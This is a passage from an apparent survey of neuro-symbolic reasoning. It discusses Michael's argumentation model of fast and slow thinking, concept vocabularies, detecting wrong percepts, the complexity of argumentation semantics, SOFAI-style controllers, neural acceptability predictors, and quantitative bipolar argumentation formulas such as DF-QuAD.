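In Michael's model, every concept has its own neural output, even those the argument layer can also reach by reasoning. So the network could have an output for "flies" and answer the question directly. This would give the argument layer a fifth argument, V: the neural module perceives that the bird flies, so it flies.

Michael uses arguments of this kind to explain the difference between System 1 and System 2. On this account, the two systems differ in how far the argument layer searches for objections before it accepts an argument. With minimal effort, it accepts V without searching for any objection, which resembles fast, intuitive thinking. With more effort, it checks other arguments, such as W and P, that may defeat V and change the answer. System 1 therefore includes more than the network, because the argument layer takes part in both kinds of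 thinking.

This version of the analogy partly avoids Melnikoff and Bargh's objection that mental processes do not fall neatly into two types, because effort comes in degrees and a designer can let the program consider one more argument at a time. Deciding how much effort a question deserves is a separate problem.

Michael also describes the two systems by the explanation behind a decision. An explanation that comes straight from neural perception resembles System 1, and one that comes from inference over concepts resembles System 2. The two descriptions do not always agree. If the program spends a long time looking for objections to V and finds none, its answer rests on perception alone, just as if it had never looked. A user who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether the program looked for objections, so the program would also need to report which ones it had considered.

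It also matters whether P has priority over V. Michael says that further arguments may defeat the percept, but does not give a general rule for when they do. If percepts always had priority over rules, further reasoning could never overturn an answer the network gave directly, but if rules always had priority, one carelessly written rule could overturn any number of correct percepts. A priority that depends on the circumstances, like the one for camera distance, would be better than either, but somebody has to write it or the system has to learn it.

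Neither working system tests this account of fast and slow reasoning, because neither network gives a quick answer that slower reasoning could overturn. In the chess program, the network identifies pieces but has no output for "stalemate", so every answer must come from the rules. The network that Thoma and colleagues use has outputs for eight concepts but none for the final decision.

Thoma and colleagues' system also uses a simple kind of argumentation. Its rules form a single list in order of priority, and the highest rule whose conditions hold decides the answer. The program can abstain when no rule applies, but it can never reach a dilemma, because no two rules have equal priority. Its rules also cannot build on one another the way P builds on W in the bird example. In 150 runs, the system had to discover a hidden set of rules while its network learned to read the images, and its median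 accuracy approached 99% by the end of training. An ordinary network trained to give the answer directly reached a median above 98% with far less computation. Thoma and colleagues describe the extra computation as a trade-off for rules that people can read.

### Statistics inside the argument layer

Michael's model separates perception fairly clearly from the arguments above it. Dietz and colleagues suggest a looser arrangement in *Argumentation*. Arguments would still be symbolic, but lower-level statistical components could influence which arguments the program builds, which it chooses to use and which win. Such a component might, for example, model associative memory or track the system's current situation.

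Every choice of an argument, counterargument or defence can make the computation much larger. A statistical component could narrow the search, much as memory seems to do for people. It might learn, for instance, that height is often worth checking when a bird's walk suggests a penguin.

But the choice of arguments can change the answer. If the component fails to suggest T for the tall bird seen from far away, the program never reaches the dilemma and concludes that the bird does not fly. Its explanation, {W, P}, would be good but not fully faithful, because the answer also depended on the component's failure to suggest T, and that failure would come from numbers that nobody can dispute directly.

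Dietz and colleagues present argumentation only as a good candidate for joining the levels of such a system. They leave open what an adequate internal representation would be, at which levels a designer should build the system, and how those levels should fit together. Part of the difficulty comes from cognitive science. The psychologist Allen Newell sorted human behaviour into bands by how long it takes, from cognitive processes of about a tenth of a second to reasoning that lasts minutes or hours, and Dietz and colleagues say that researchers still have no agreed way to connect theories of the different bands. Their proposal is therefore much less specific than Michael's, which at least identifies the operations a programmer would need to write.

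### Who chooses the concepts?

Everything in Michael's model depends on the list of concepts. In the systems built so far, the researchers wrote the list and made sure it covered everything the network would meet. Thoma and colleagues fixed eight concepts in advance, named a1 to a8, and represented each with an image of a handwritten digit, 1 if the concept was true and 2 if it was false. Images of digits also stood for the pieces in the chess experiments. These tests show that the modules can work together when the list is right, but not how to find the right list for real-world photographs.

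The list has to be detailed enough for the people who will use it. *Argumentation* gives the example of a brain scan that a system classifies as showing mild cognitive impairment. The system could give a small hippocampus as the reason, and a doctor would normally accept that. Another doctor might ask what counts as small, and the system could reply with a numerical threshold. Hardly anyone would ask for a reason beyond that. How much explanation is needed depends on who is asking and why, so a single list may not suit everybody.

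A longer list of concepts is not always better, because each new yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations that abduction may have to consider. Eight concepts have 256 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Thoma and colleagues leave larger sets of concepts and data from real situations to future work.

Michael would let users shape the vocabulary through *machine coaching*, in which a person asks the system for its reasons and answers a bad one with a counterargument. This could work well for reducible concepts, because the person can define them using concepts the system already has. Adding an irreducible concept takes more work. If a birdwatcher objects that the system ignores beak shape, the network needs a new output and has to learn to recognise beak shapes before any argument can use them.

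Concepts could also emerge from the network's own training, a line of research that Dietz and colleagues mention with interest. Nobody would then have to write the list of concepts, but somebody would still have to work out what each new concept means and name it. The name may be wrong, which would bring back the mismatch that Michael's named concepts were supposed to prevent.

### What happens to things without a name?

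The chess translator always picks one of eight options for each square. If somebody put a coin on the board, the translator would report a piece or an empty square, whichever had the highest number. Even if all eight numbers were low, the symbolic module would receive the same kind of statement as it would for a clear image of a queen.

The bird rules have a similar gap. An ostrich is over a metre tall and does not fly, but the system has no concept for ostriches. Given a good close-range photograph of one, the neural module would correctly report a tall bird. The argument layer would then conclude that the bird flies, and because it would have no opposing argument, it would give a definite answer rather than a dilemma. The layer's ability to report uncertainty is useful only when it has a concept that supports an opposing argument.

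Abduction cannot supply the missing concept. Kakas and Michael explain that the designer normally specifies in advance which terms an abductive explanation may use, and that the explanations are in a sense already contained in the system's knowledge. If those terms include "penguin" but not "ostrich", abduction can produce the explanation that a bird is a penguin, but not that it is an ostrich.

Kakas and Michael describe a partial remedy, using an old example about beans. Someone has drawn only white beans from a bag so far, so they adopt the rule that all *normal* beans in the bag are white. When a black bean turns up, they can keep the rule and conclude that this bean is not normal. "Not normal" is a placeholder for an exception nobody has described yet. Later, they may notice that the black beans are all small and replace the placeholder with this more informative description.

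A rule that normal birds fly could handle the ostrich in the same way, but only once the system had evidence that the ostrich does not fly. A photograph of an ostrich standing still would give it no reason to doubt that the bird was normal. The placeholder "normal" therefore mainly helps a system store exceptions it has already noticed.

### Can the argument layer catch a wrong percept?

The argument layer never receives the photograph, so it can only compare reports with one another and with its rules. Tsamoura and Michael use *integrity constraints*, which specify combinations that cannot occur. In their chess example, two pieces cannot occupy the same square, the same kind of piece cannot appear twice, and the two kings cannot attack each other. If the network reports two white queens, the symbolic module returns a special symbol instead of an answer. The symbol indicates that at least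 one report is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one.

Many mistakes break no constraint. In one position that Tsamoura and Michael describe, a queen and a rook stalemate the black king. If the network mistakes the rook for a bishop, the board is still legal, but the king has a safe square. The system then returns the wrong answer without any sign of a problem.

Abduction can find this mistake if the right answer is known. Given that the position is a draw, the program looks for the legal board closest to the network's output and finds one with a rook where the network identified a bishop. It can then use that board to correct the network. This works during training, when each example comes with its answer. Once the system is in use, it doesn't have the answer, and the only warning comes from a constraint or a conflicting argument.

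Even in training, a system can give correct answers while its neural network misreads the images. Thoma and colleagues found that their system sometimes got stuck when it added a rule whose conditions were all positive or all negative, such as "if a1 and a2 are true, answer yes". The network could then learn to report every image as true, whatever it showed, so the rule always applied and the system gave the same answer to every example. Since that answer was correct for a good share of the examples, the selection process favoured this system over others. Most runs eventually escaped this state, though one took from the 3rd generation to the 21st to do so.

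No constraint on a single example would have caught this problem, because all eight concepts can be true at once. It becomes visible only when the network outputs the same combination for every one of many examples. Somebody therefore needs to monitor such a system's percepts over time as well as its individual arguments.

A second report on the same question can expose an error in the first, as when a bird's height counts against a wrong report about its walk. This doesn't work if both reports are wrong together. For example, a network that judges both height and distance from one photograph may mistake a small bird nearby for a large one further away, getting both wrong. A separate distance sensor would not make the same mistake.

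Some wrong percepts do no harm because they don't change the final decision. Michael (2023), in *Autodidactic and coachable neural architectures*, argues that the effect of that decision is what matters to a user, so people should not judge a system by the network's predictions alone. In the last stage of the bird example, the answer is "flies" whether or not the report about the walk is correct. If the report about height is wrong, the answer should be "does not fly", and if the report about distance is wrong, it should be a dilemma. A program could find which reports affect the answer by reversing each one in turn and running deduction again, so a person would know which to check first.

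The mistake may also be in the rules. Some emperor penguins are over a metre tall. If the camera is close to one, all four reports can be correct, yet the argument layer concludes that the penguin flies. Suppose a trainer then gives the system the right answer, "does not fly". Abduction does not change the rules, so the smallest change it can find is to reject the report that the bird was over a metre tall. Training on that result would teach the network to misjudge the height of penguins, even though the mistake was in the rule about height.

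A diagram of the two modules does not show which of them should change. Michael, in *From a Neural-Symbolic Means to the Inductive-Instructional End*, makes the more general point that systems with the same layout can learn in very different ways, depending on what the rules are for. If the rules describe the world, a tall penguin is evidence against the rule about height, and the system should revise it. If they record what a user wants, such as a park ranger's instruction to treat every bird over a metre tall as a possible escaped ostrich, a tall penguin gives the system no reason to change them, and only the ranger can do so.

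## When should slow reasoning start, and when should it stop?

In Michael's model, fast and slow thinking differ in how long the argument layer searches for objections before it accepts an answer. The model does not specify how long that should be, so a system still needs a way to decide whether to search at all and when to stop. The argumentation framework cannot provide this, because it determines which sets of arguments are acceptable but not how much time to spend finding them.

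### How the work grows

A complete search covers every counterargument to an answer, every defence against each counterargument, and every counterargument to those defences. How long this takes depends on which question the program has to answer.

Checking whether an argument belongs to the grounded set takes the least computation. The method for finding that set settles at least one argument per round, so n arguments need at most n rounds, each with at most n² attacks to check. The method therefore runs in polynomial time, with at most n³ checks in total, and doubling the number of arguments multiplies that limit by eight.

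Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred set is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a given set is acceptable and contains the argument, but no known method finds such a set quickly in every case. The obvious method is to try every set, but 40 arguments already form about a trillion.

Deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred set is harder still. *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems* describes such an argument as one that must be believed if anything is. To answer no, a program needs a preferred set that leaves the argument out. But even checking that a given set is preferred is hard, because a larger acceptable set might contain it. *On Concise Encodings of Preferred Extensions* points out that there can also be exponentially many preferred sets. Twenty separate stand-offs like Nixon's involve only 40 arguments but have more than a million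 preferred sets.

These results describe the worst case, and real problems are often easier. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, 2025) reports how exact solvers did on 322 frameworks of at least 100 arguments each, with 20 minutes of processor time per question. The scores imply that the winner, mu-toksia, answered at least 96% of the questions about some preferred set and at least 94% of those about every preferred set. An argument layer that helps to steer a car would still need a shortcut, but one that advises a doctor overnight might not.

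Cutting the search short is risky because the answer at that point may be the opposite of the one a finished search would give. Suppose b attacks a, c attacks b, d attacks c, and so on, with no attacks in return. A program that has found only a accepts it. Once it finds b it rejects a, and once it finds c it accepts a again. The answer can flip with every new argument, so a long stretch without a change doesn't guarantee that the next argument won't change it.

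### Searching only what comes to mind

Dietz and colleagues sketch a way to limit the search using ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition. ACT-R stores knowledge in *chunks*, each with a number called its activation. A chunk's activation depends on how recently and how often the model has used it, how closely it relates to the current context, and random noise. A memory query returns the matching chunk with the highest activation.

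In the usual version of ACT-R, recency and frequency contribute ln(Σ t^−0.5), where each t is the number of seconds since one past use. A chunk the model used 4 and 100 seconds ago gets ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. A chunk it used once, an hour ago, gets about −4.1.

In the sketch, each chunk holds a whole argument. To find an objection in the library example, the model searches its memory for an argument that starts from the same fact and supports the opposite position. The context affects which argument it retrieves. If the context favors reasons to study over conditions for studying, the model may never retrieve the argument that the library is closed, and it then concludes that the student will study late. Because of the noise, different runs can give different answers, so a model like this could predict what share of people will give each answer, which the plain argumentation model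 cannot do. But its activation values would need to come from independent data, or they could be adjusted to fit any percentage.

In an AI system, familiar objections get more activation, but the objection that decides an unusual case is often one the system has rarely needed. In a house that seldom loses power, for example, an argument about power cuts would have low activation even on an evening when it mattered.

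Another option is to start slow reasoning only when someone objects. Kakas and Michael (2016), in *Cognitive Systems*, describe experiments in which people offered fairly naive arguments until someone challenged them. When mock jurors who had reached a verdict were shown a different one, almost all quickly found arguments against it. Kakas and Michael conclude that a program could also reason "on demand" and defend its answer only against challenges that arise. This suits an assistant talking to a well-informed user, but a program that acts alone has nobody to challenge it. Even when challenged, the jurors mostly strengthened the case for the verdict they already had.

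For assistants that help with everyday decisions, Kakas and Michael recommend the grounded set, which is also the fast choice. With it, however, the program can no longer distinguish a dilemma from an abstention.

### Replacing logic with association

A program can also spend less effort on each argument instead of considering fewer arguments. Bisquert, Croitoru and colleagues model how people do this in *Towards an Understanding of Human Persuasion and Biases in Argumentation*. In their model, a person who is engaged with a question and knows enough about it evaluates an argument by logic. When this takes too much effort or the person lacks the knowledge, they replace some of the logical steps with associations.

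In the bird example, someone in a hurry might associate the penguin-like walk directly with not flying. This shortcut is quicker and often gives the same answer, but it skips the middle step, "it is a penguin". That makes the conclusion harder to challenge, because the argument that the bird is too tall to be a penguin targets the missing step.

Bisquert and colleagues separate two kinds of failure. A conclusion may conflict with what the agent knows, or the agent may put its effort into the wrong inferences. Stopping at the wrong time is a failure of the second kind, and it can happen even if every step is valid. Their model is better suited to studying such choices than to making them quickly, because it assumes that one can compute and compare many possible lines of reasoning, which takes more work than following one.

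### SOFAI's controller

SOFAI, which stands for Slow and Fast AI, gives the decision to a separate controller. Two papers on the architecture, *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) and *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023), describe the switching rule:

1. A fast solver proposes a solution and reports how confident it is.
2. The controller makes a quick check. If the confidence is high enough, it accepts the solution.
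3. If not, the controller estimates how much better the slow solver's solution would be, what it would cost, and whether the system has the time and resources.
4. The controller runs the slow solver only if the expected improvement is worth the cost. Otherwise it keeps the fast solution.

The controller thus has its own fast and slow stages, which keep it from spending more time choosing a solver than the problem warrants.

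The most recent test, *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026), had a simulated robot navigate around obstacles on a flat surface. The fast solver was a neural network. The slow solver was either MPC, which repeatedly optimises a stretch of the future path, or CBF, which needs less computation and corrects only the next move. To choose between fast and slow, the controller simulated the network's path rather than relying on confidence. It accepted the path only if it reached the goal without a collision. Otherwise, it called the slow solver if there was enough time.

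| Planner | Problems solved | Mean time | 90th-percentile time | Path quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 36.4% | 0.23 s | 0.31 s | 0.60 |
| CBF alone | 82.0% | 0.66 s | 1.45 s | 0.80 |
| Network, then CBF | 84.1% | 0.98 s | 2.28 s | 0.73 |
| MPC alone | 84.8% | 5.71 s | 7.09 s | 0.84 |
| Network, then MPC | 85.1% | 4.98 s | 8.09 s | 0.78 |

Adding the network to MPC cut the mean time by 13% and solved slightly more problems, but adding it to CBF made planning about 50% slower. The network runs on every problem but saves time only on those it solves, so it reduces the mean time only if the share it solves, multiplied by the time of the slow solver (MPC or CBF), exceeds the network's own time. On maps with a few large obstacles, the network alone solved 83% of problems and took 0.11 seconds on average, but CBF needed only 0.12 seconds, so even a perfect controller could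 not have saved time. MPC took 3.4 seconds on the same maps, and adding the network reduced this to 1.5 seconds.

Two drawbacks don't show up in the averages. Hard problems took longer with the network than with MPC alone, because the system first spent time on a failed attempt. The paths were also worse, since the controller accepted the first path that passed the check without running MPC to look for a better one.

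An argument layer could use a similar check to confirm quickly that a set of arguments is acceptable. But a definite conclusion also requires that no acceptable set supports the opposite, and no comparably quick check exists for that. A controller that stopped at the first acceptable set would therefore report many dilemmas as definite conclusions.

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of SOFAI with two language models. The fast one answers directly, and the slow one is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In one task, the models had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. The controller computed the share of connections whose two points had different colours. If the share was below 100%, the controller listed the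 mistakes and asked the fast model to try again. It called the reasoning model after a set number of failed attempts, or sooner if the answers stopped improving.

On graphs with 25 points, this system solved 42% of problems and the reasoning model alone solved 2%. On fixing bugs in Python programs, the figures were 70% and 37%. The models were small, with about 8 billion parameters each, so the 2% is weak evidence of what larger reasoning models can do. The comparison also favoured the combined system, because its fast model received corrections over up to 15 attempts and the reasoning model alone received none. The results on speed are unclear, because Khandelwal and colleagues describe the reasoning model as faster on average in one passage and as much slower in others.

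Both projects tested whether to give the slow solver the fast solver's failed attempt. The attempt helped the reasoning model fix bugs, where most of the program was already right, but made it worse at graph colouring, where one mistake can mean starting again. In the robot study, starting MPC from the network's rejected path did not consistently make it faster. On maps with dead ends that look like shortcuts, it reduced the number of problems solved from 331 to 311 out of 364. A slow process that starts from a bad guess can end up near that guess, so an argument layer may work better if it builds the case against a percept before examining the case for it.

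### Predicting which arguments will stand

The slow process can also use a fast neural network in place of the search itself. The network receives the framework as a diagram of arguments and attacks and predicts which arguments a full search would accept.

*A graph convolutional network-based solver for approximating argument acceptability* (Malmqvist, Nightingale and Yuan, 2025) describes one such predictor, AFGCN. Each layer of the network updates every argument's numbers using those of the arguments connected to it, so information about attacks spreads through the diagram. For small and medium frameworks, AFGCN typically classifies every argument in 10 to 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to compute the grounded set, which the network can use as an extra input.

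With that input, AFGCN was 84% accurate at predicting whether an argument belongs to some preferred set and 88% accurate at predicting whether it belongs to all of them. Answering yes only for arguments in the grounded set, which requires no training, was 64% and 85% accurate. The network therefore improved accuracy on the second question by less than three percentage points. On the first question, it found 69% of the acceptable arguments, compared with 38% for the grounded-set method. However, about one in eight of the network's yes answers were wrong, while the grounded-set method never produces a wrong yes.

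Accuracy alone can be misleading when most arguments in a collection are unacceptable. In a 2020 experiment that Malmqvist and colleagues cite, one version of the network was 98% accurate at deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred set, but it recognised only 0.33% of the arguments that do.

The 2025 competition also had a track for solvers that may give wrong answers, with a limit of 60 seconds per question. The table shows the number of correct answers on the 322 frameworks for FastAFGCN, which Malmqvist entered, and Scallop, which also competed as an exact solver.

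| Does the argument belong to ... | FastAFGCN | Scallop | Best in the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| some preferred set? | 226 | 304 | 304 |
| every preferred set? | 298 | 291 | 306 |
| some stable set? | 241 | 310 | 310 |
| every stable set? | 168 | 307 | 307 |

FastAFGCN beat Scallop only on the question about every preferred set, which is the hardest of the four in theory. When a minute was available, conventional solving was usually the better choice. Prediction makes the most sense when a system has only milliseconds or has to ask the same kind of question thousands of times.

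Prediction is less accurate when the network has to work with rules and assumptions. Gehlot, Rapberger and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, trained networks to predict whether an assumption belongs to some stable set. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a network misses acceptable assumptions or wrongly accepts others. The best score was 0.71 on small frameworks and 0.65 overall. They also used the predictions to build whole stable sets one assumption at a time. This scored above 0.85 on small frameworks but only about 0.58 on large ones, where an early mistake can affect more later choices.

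A bare yes or no also gives a person nothing to examine. Malmqvist and colleagues illustrate their software with a ring of three arguments, each attacking the next, in which no argument is acceptable. They state that A is acceptable because it belongs to the preferred set {A, C}, but C attacks A. The mistake is easy to spot because they named the set. A system could require its network to name a set with every yes, accept the answer only if the set passes the quick check, and send everything else to an exact solver.

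### Confident and wrong

A controller that relies on the fast module's confidence will never examine mistakes the module makes with high confidence. It therefore depends on the module being less confident when it is wrong, and a module can be fairly accurate without this being true.

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in small, fast decision models that chose what to do next in the video game Doom. The score was the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. Five models had almost the same accuracy, between 54% and 60%, but their scores ranged from 60% to 89%.

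The model with 89% overall was nearly always right about fights and always wrong about when to leave the level, and its confidence was high in fights and low at exits. Within a single kind of situation, though, its confidence was almost useless, at 52%. A controller could use that confidence to decide which kinds of question to pass on, but not to detect which answers about fights were wrong.

Bailo found that passing the least confident answers to a reasoning model raised accuracy by 13 percentage points more than passing on the same number at random. The difference was 8 points when Bailo shuffled the order of the options. Accuracy here means agreement with hand-written rules for playing the game. Bailo also cites ReDAct, a system in which a small language model matched a large one on two simulated tasks by handing over about 15% of its decisions.

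A confidence threshold can't catch errors made with full confidence. A controller could also send a small random share of confident answers to the slow solver. If 1% of confident answers are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The results would show the designer how far to trust the threshold, though most individual mistakes would still go uncorrected.

### Models that decide how long to think

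Reasoning models themselves determine when to stop reasoning and answer. Bailo's experiment shows that how much a model reasons can greatly affect its accuracy. Two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, answered 600 questions about the game, first without reasoning and then with up to 4,000 tokens of it (a token is a word or part of a word). Reasoning raised Qwen3.6's accuracy from 58% to 69% but lowered Gemma 4's from 57% to 50%.

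Gemma 4's main problem was failing to stop in time, and it didn't necessarily reason worse than Qwen3.6. It failed to finish within the limit on 199 questions, each of which counted as wrong, while Qwen3.6 failed to finish on only 13. On the questions each model finished, Gemma 4 was right about 75% of the time and Qwen3.6 about 71%, although Gemma 4 may have finished the easier ones. A controller might have helped by giving Gemma 4 more time, or by cutting it off and using its quick answer.

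Bailo then let the fast models play while Qwen3.6 reasoned in the background. Reasoning started when the fast model had been uncertain several times in a row, or when the player was stuck, kept repeating a command or had stopped reaching new places. The game did not pause, so 12 seconds of reasoning used up 12 seconds of play. The player explored more of the map and opened more doors when it followed the reasoner's plans to the end. A fixed rule that ordered the player to explore whenever the same triggers fired also increased both, although the player died more often under that rule. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from interrupting the fast model rather than from the reasoning.

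In 33 games, no version reached the exit. When Bailo told the reasoner that some doors need keys, it mistook ordinary doors for locked ones. Its description of the game did not show which doors were locked, so it could not have worked this out by reasoning for longer.

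## How can a neural network's output become the strength of an argument?

A network may return 0.8 for "this bird walks like a penguin", but Dung's frameworks cannot represent that number. They record which arguments attack which, and a priority adds only that one argument is stronger than another. The chess translator avoids this problem by discarding the number, and the network's confidence is lost with it. Some researchers instead keep the numbers and use them in calculations in the argument layer.

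### Frameworks with base scores

A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* consists of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a base score from 0 to 1 for each argument. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, describes the base score as an argument's strength before considering its relations to other arguments. A formula called a gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength, from 0 (full rejection) to 1 (full acceptance).

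*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) counts DF-QuAD among the most popular formulas. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* to fix an older formula that could produce sudden jumps in strength. Under the older formula, adding one very weak supporter to a claim with very strong attackers and no supporters could raise its strength from 0 to a fairly high value.

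DF-QuAD first combines the strengths x₁, ..., xₖ of a claim's supporters:

F(x₁, ..., xₖ) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ... (1 − xₖ)

If there are no supporters, F is 0. The same formula combines the attackers. Let b be the claim's base score, S the combined support and A the combined attack. The claim's final strength is then

- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A
- b − b(A − S) if A is larger.

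Stronger support moves the claim from its base score part of the way towards 1, and stronger attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

For example, the claim that a bird is a penguin might have a base score of 0.5. Its supporters are "it walks like a penguin" (0.8) and "it has black and white feathers" (0.5), and its attacker is "it is over a metre tall" (0.6). The combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the combined attack is 0.6. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.65.

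Arguments further back in the chain work the same way. Suppose "the camera is too far away to judge height" has a strength of 0.5 and attacks the height argument. This lowers the height argument from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the claim to 0.80. The claim recovers only partly, since it would have been at 0.95 without any argument about height. Rahwan's participants also showed partial recovery.

### A small error can change the verdict

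A system that has to act on a strength of 0.65 needs cut-offs. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) treats a claim as false at one third or below, true at two thirds or above, and uncertain in between. The penguin claim, at 0.65, is therefore uncertain. If the height argument scores 0.5 instead of 0.6, the claim's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.70 and the system treats it as true. The verdict changes at a height score of about 0.567, so an error of less than 0.04 in that score is enough to change it.

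Calibration is important because an argument layer does arithmetic with a network's scores, so their actual values matter. When a well-calibrated network returns 0.6, for example, it is right about 60% of the time. By contrast, a controller that decides when to start slow reasoning mainly needs the scores to be in the right order.

Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. If the network overstates all three scores by 0.1, the combined support rises from 0.9 to 0.96 and the combined attack from 0.6 to 0.7. The claim's strength falls to 0.63, even though two of the three inflated arguments support it, because the combined support was already close to its maximum and had less room to grow than the attack.

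Overconfidence does the most damage when a network's output is near 1. Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that one supporter of strength 1 brings the combined support to 1, whatever the other supporters are. An attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1 therefore cancel, and adding arguments on either side changes nothing. A network that returns 0.99 when it is right only 80% of the time comes close to causing this problem.

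The final strength also doesn't distinguish a dilemma from an abstention. A claim with a base score of 0.5 has a strength of 0.5 both when there are no arguments for or against it and when its combined support (S) and combined attack (A) are both 0.9. A program can preserve the difference by reporting S and A along with the final strength.

### What does a base score measure?

An engineer can correct badly calibrated scores by comparing them with labelled examples, but first has to know what a score should represent. The network's 0.8 for the walk may be the probability that the bird walks like a penguin. The argument is that the bird is a penguin because it walks like one, so the argument's strength should also depend on how strongly the walk suggests a penguin. If the network is 95% sure of the walk, but only half the birds that walk that way are penguins, a base score of 0.95 is much too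 high.

Researchers have not settled on one meaning of argument strength. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) describes it as "credence or importance", but a statement can be certain and barely relevant. Freedman and colleagues ask a language model how confident it is that an argument makes a compelling case. They instruct it to consider both how well the argument supports the claim and whether the argument is true, and in the same instructions they call its answer the likelihood that the argument is valid.

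They judge the scores partly by the verdicts those scores produce, and do not assume that each argument has one correct score. With the same arguments, accuracy on one set of claims was 55.5% when every score was 0.5 and 67.7% with the best learned scores. But a set of scores can give good verdicts overall even if some of them badly misstate how good a particular argument is. A score of 0.8 also doesn't show a reader whether to dispute the fact an argument relies on or that fact's relevance.

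DF-QuAD also does not return a probability when its inputs are probabilities. The first step can be interpreted as a probability calculation, since F is the chance that at least one of several independent events occurs. But the second step, which subtracts attack from support, is not a rule of probability, so a strength of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of such birds are penguins.

Probabilistic argumentation keeps the connection but takes more computation. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) explains that it considers every framework that results from including or leaving out each uncertain argument. Twenty uncertain arguments already give more than a million frameworks. A gradual formula needs only one pass through the arguments if there are no cycles, which makes it attractive for a system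 with little time to reason.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the penguin claim has only the walk argument (0.8) for it and the height argument (0.6) against it. Its strength is 0.60. The network also has an output for "waddles", which responds to the same features of the image and also returns 0.8. If the argument layer adds this as a second supporter, the combined support rises to 0.96 and the claim's strength to 0.68, so the system now accepts the claim even though it has no new evidence.

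The formula cannot account for the repetition because it uses only the scores and the pattern of attacks and supports. *Strict monotonicity*, a property that researchers look for in a gradual semantics, even requires this mistake. Under its definition, an extra supporter with any strength at all must make a claim stronger, even if it repeats another supporter. According to Potyka, DF-QuAD has this property except when a base score is exactly 0 or 1.

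D'Avila Garcez, Gabbay and Lamb (2005) report in *Value-based Argumentation Frameworks as Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems* that the philosopher John Pollock denied that separate arguments should add up, while Bart Verheij defended the idea. The paper's example is a head of state who must decide whether to remove a dictator by force. Four intelligence reports favour it, each with a weight of 3, and the likely loss of life counts against it with a weight of −5. The sum is 7, which favours war. This is reasonable if the reports are independent, but if all four came from one informant, a fairer sum would be 3 − 5 = −2.

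A formula can avoid double counting by using only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker, an option that Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2026) list in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*. The waddle would then add nothing to the walk, but the feathers would also add nothing, even though they are separate evidence.

In 2018, Amgoud and colleagues proposed gradual semantics that account for similarity between arguments. These semantics need the similarities as input, and comparing the arguments' wording is an unreliable way to get them. "It is over a metre tall" and "its wings are too long for a penguin" sound like different reasons, but one wrong estimate of the bird's distance could produce both. To detect such a shared error, the argument layer needs a record of where each score came from.

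### What other formulas change

Another popular formula, quadratic energy, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get a total t. It then moves the base score t²/(1 + t²) of the way towards 1 if t is positive, or towards 0 if t is negative. The Euler-based formula uses the same total, but its result is never below the square of the base score. A claim that starts at 0.6 therefore cannot drop below 0.36, so a cut-off of one third would never reject it.

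Alfano and colleagues compare formulas on a claim about AI and employment that has a base score of 0.5, an attacker of 0.9 and supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows the results for that claim and for the original penguin example. The last row is for one of their new formulas.

| Formula | Penguin claim | Employment claim |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.66 | 0.37 |
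| Euler-based | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Modified quadratic energy | 0.53 | 0.46 |

For each claim, all four formulas change the strength in the same direction. But with cut-offs at one third and two thirds, the employment claim counts as rejected under DF-QuAD and as uncertain under the other three, so cut-offs a designer sets for one formula may not suit another.

Suppose every argument, including the claim, starts at a strength of 1. Under quadratic energy, two attackers reduce the claim to 0.2. Adding five more attackers and five supporters leaves it at 0.2, because t, the supporters' total strength minus the attackers', is still −2. Alfano and colleagues consider this a fault, since seven attackers against five supporters is nearly balanced. Their modified formula replaces t with t × |t| divided by the total strength of both sides, which raises the claim from 0.2 to 0.9.

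Whether this is an improvement depends on what the arguments are. If they are opinions in a debate, seven against five looks like a close result. But for independent pieces of evidence of equal weight, probability theory supports the older behaviour, because each piece for the claim cancels one against it and only the difference between the two numbers matters.

The new formula satisfies all twelve properties that Alfano and colleagues test, and avoids DF-QuAD's problem with strengths of exactly 1. But it still double counts. In the example with the walk and the height, adding the waddle raises the claim's strength from 0.50 to 0.59. The choice of formula may matter less in practice than the scores. When Freedman and colleagues retrained their scoring models with quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD, neither was consistently better.

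### Turning arguments into a neural network

So far, the network has supplied numbers and a separate formula has combined them. But a neural network also adds up weighted reasons, and researchers have translated argumentation frameworks into neural networks and vice versa.

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues start from the arguments. Their main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin, breaks into Carla's house and uses some of hers. In the *value-based* framework they use, each argument appeals to a value such as life or property, and an attack can fail if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher.

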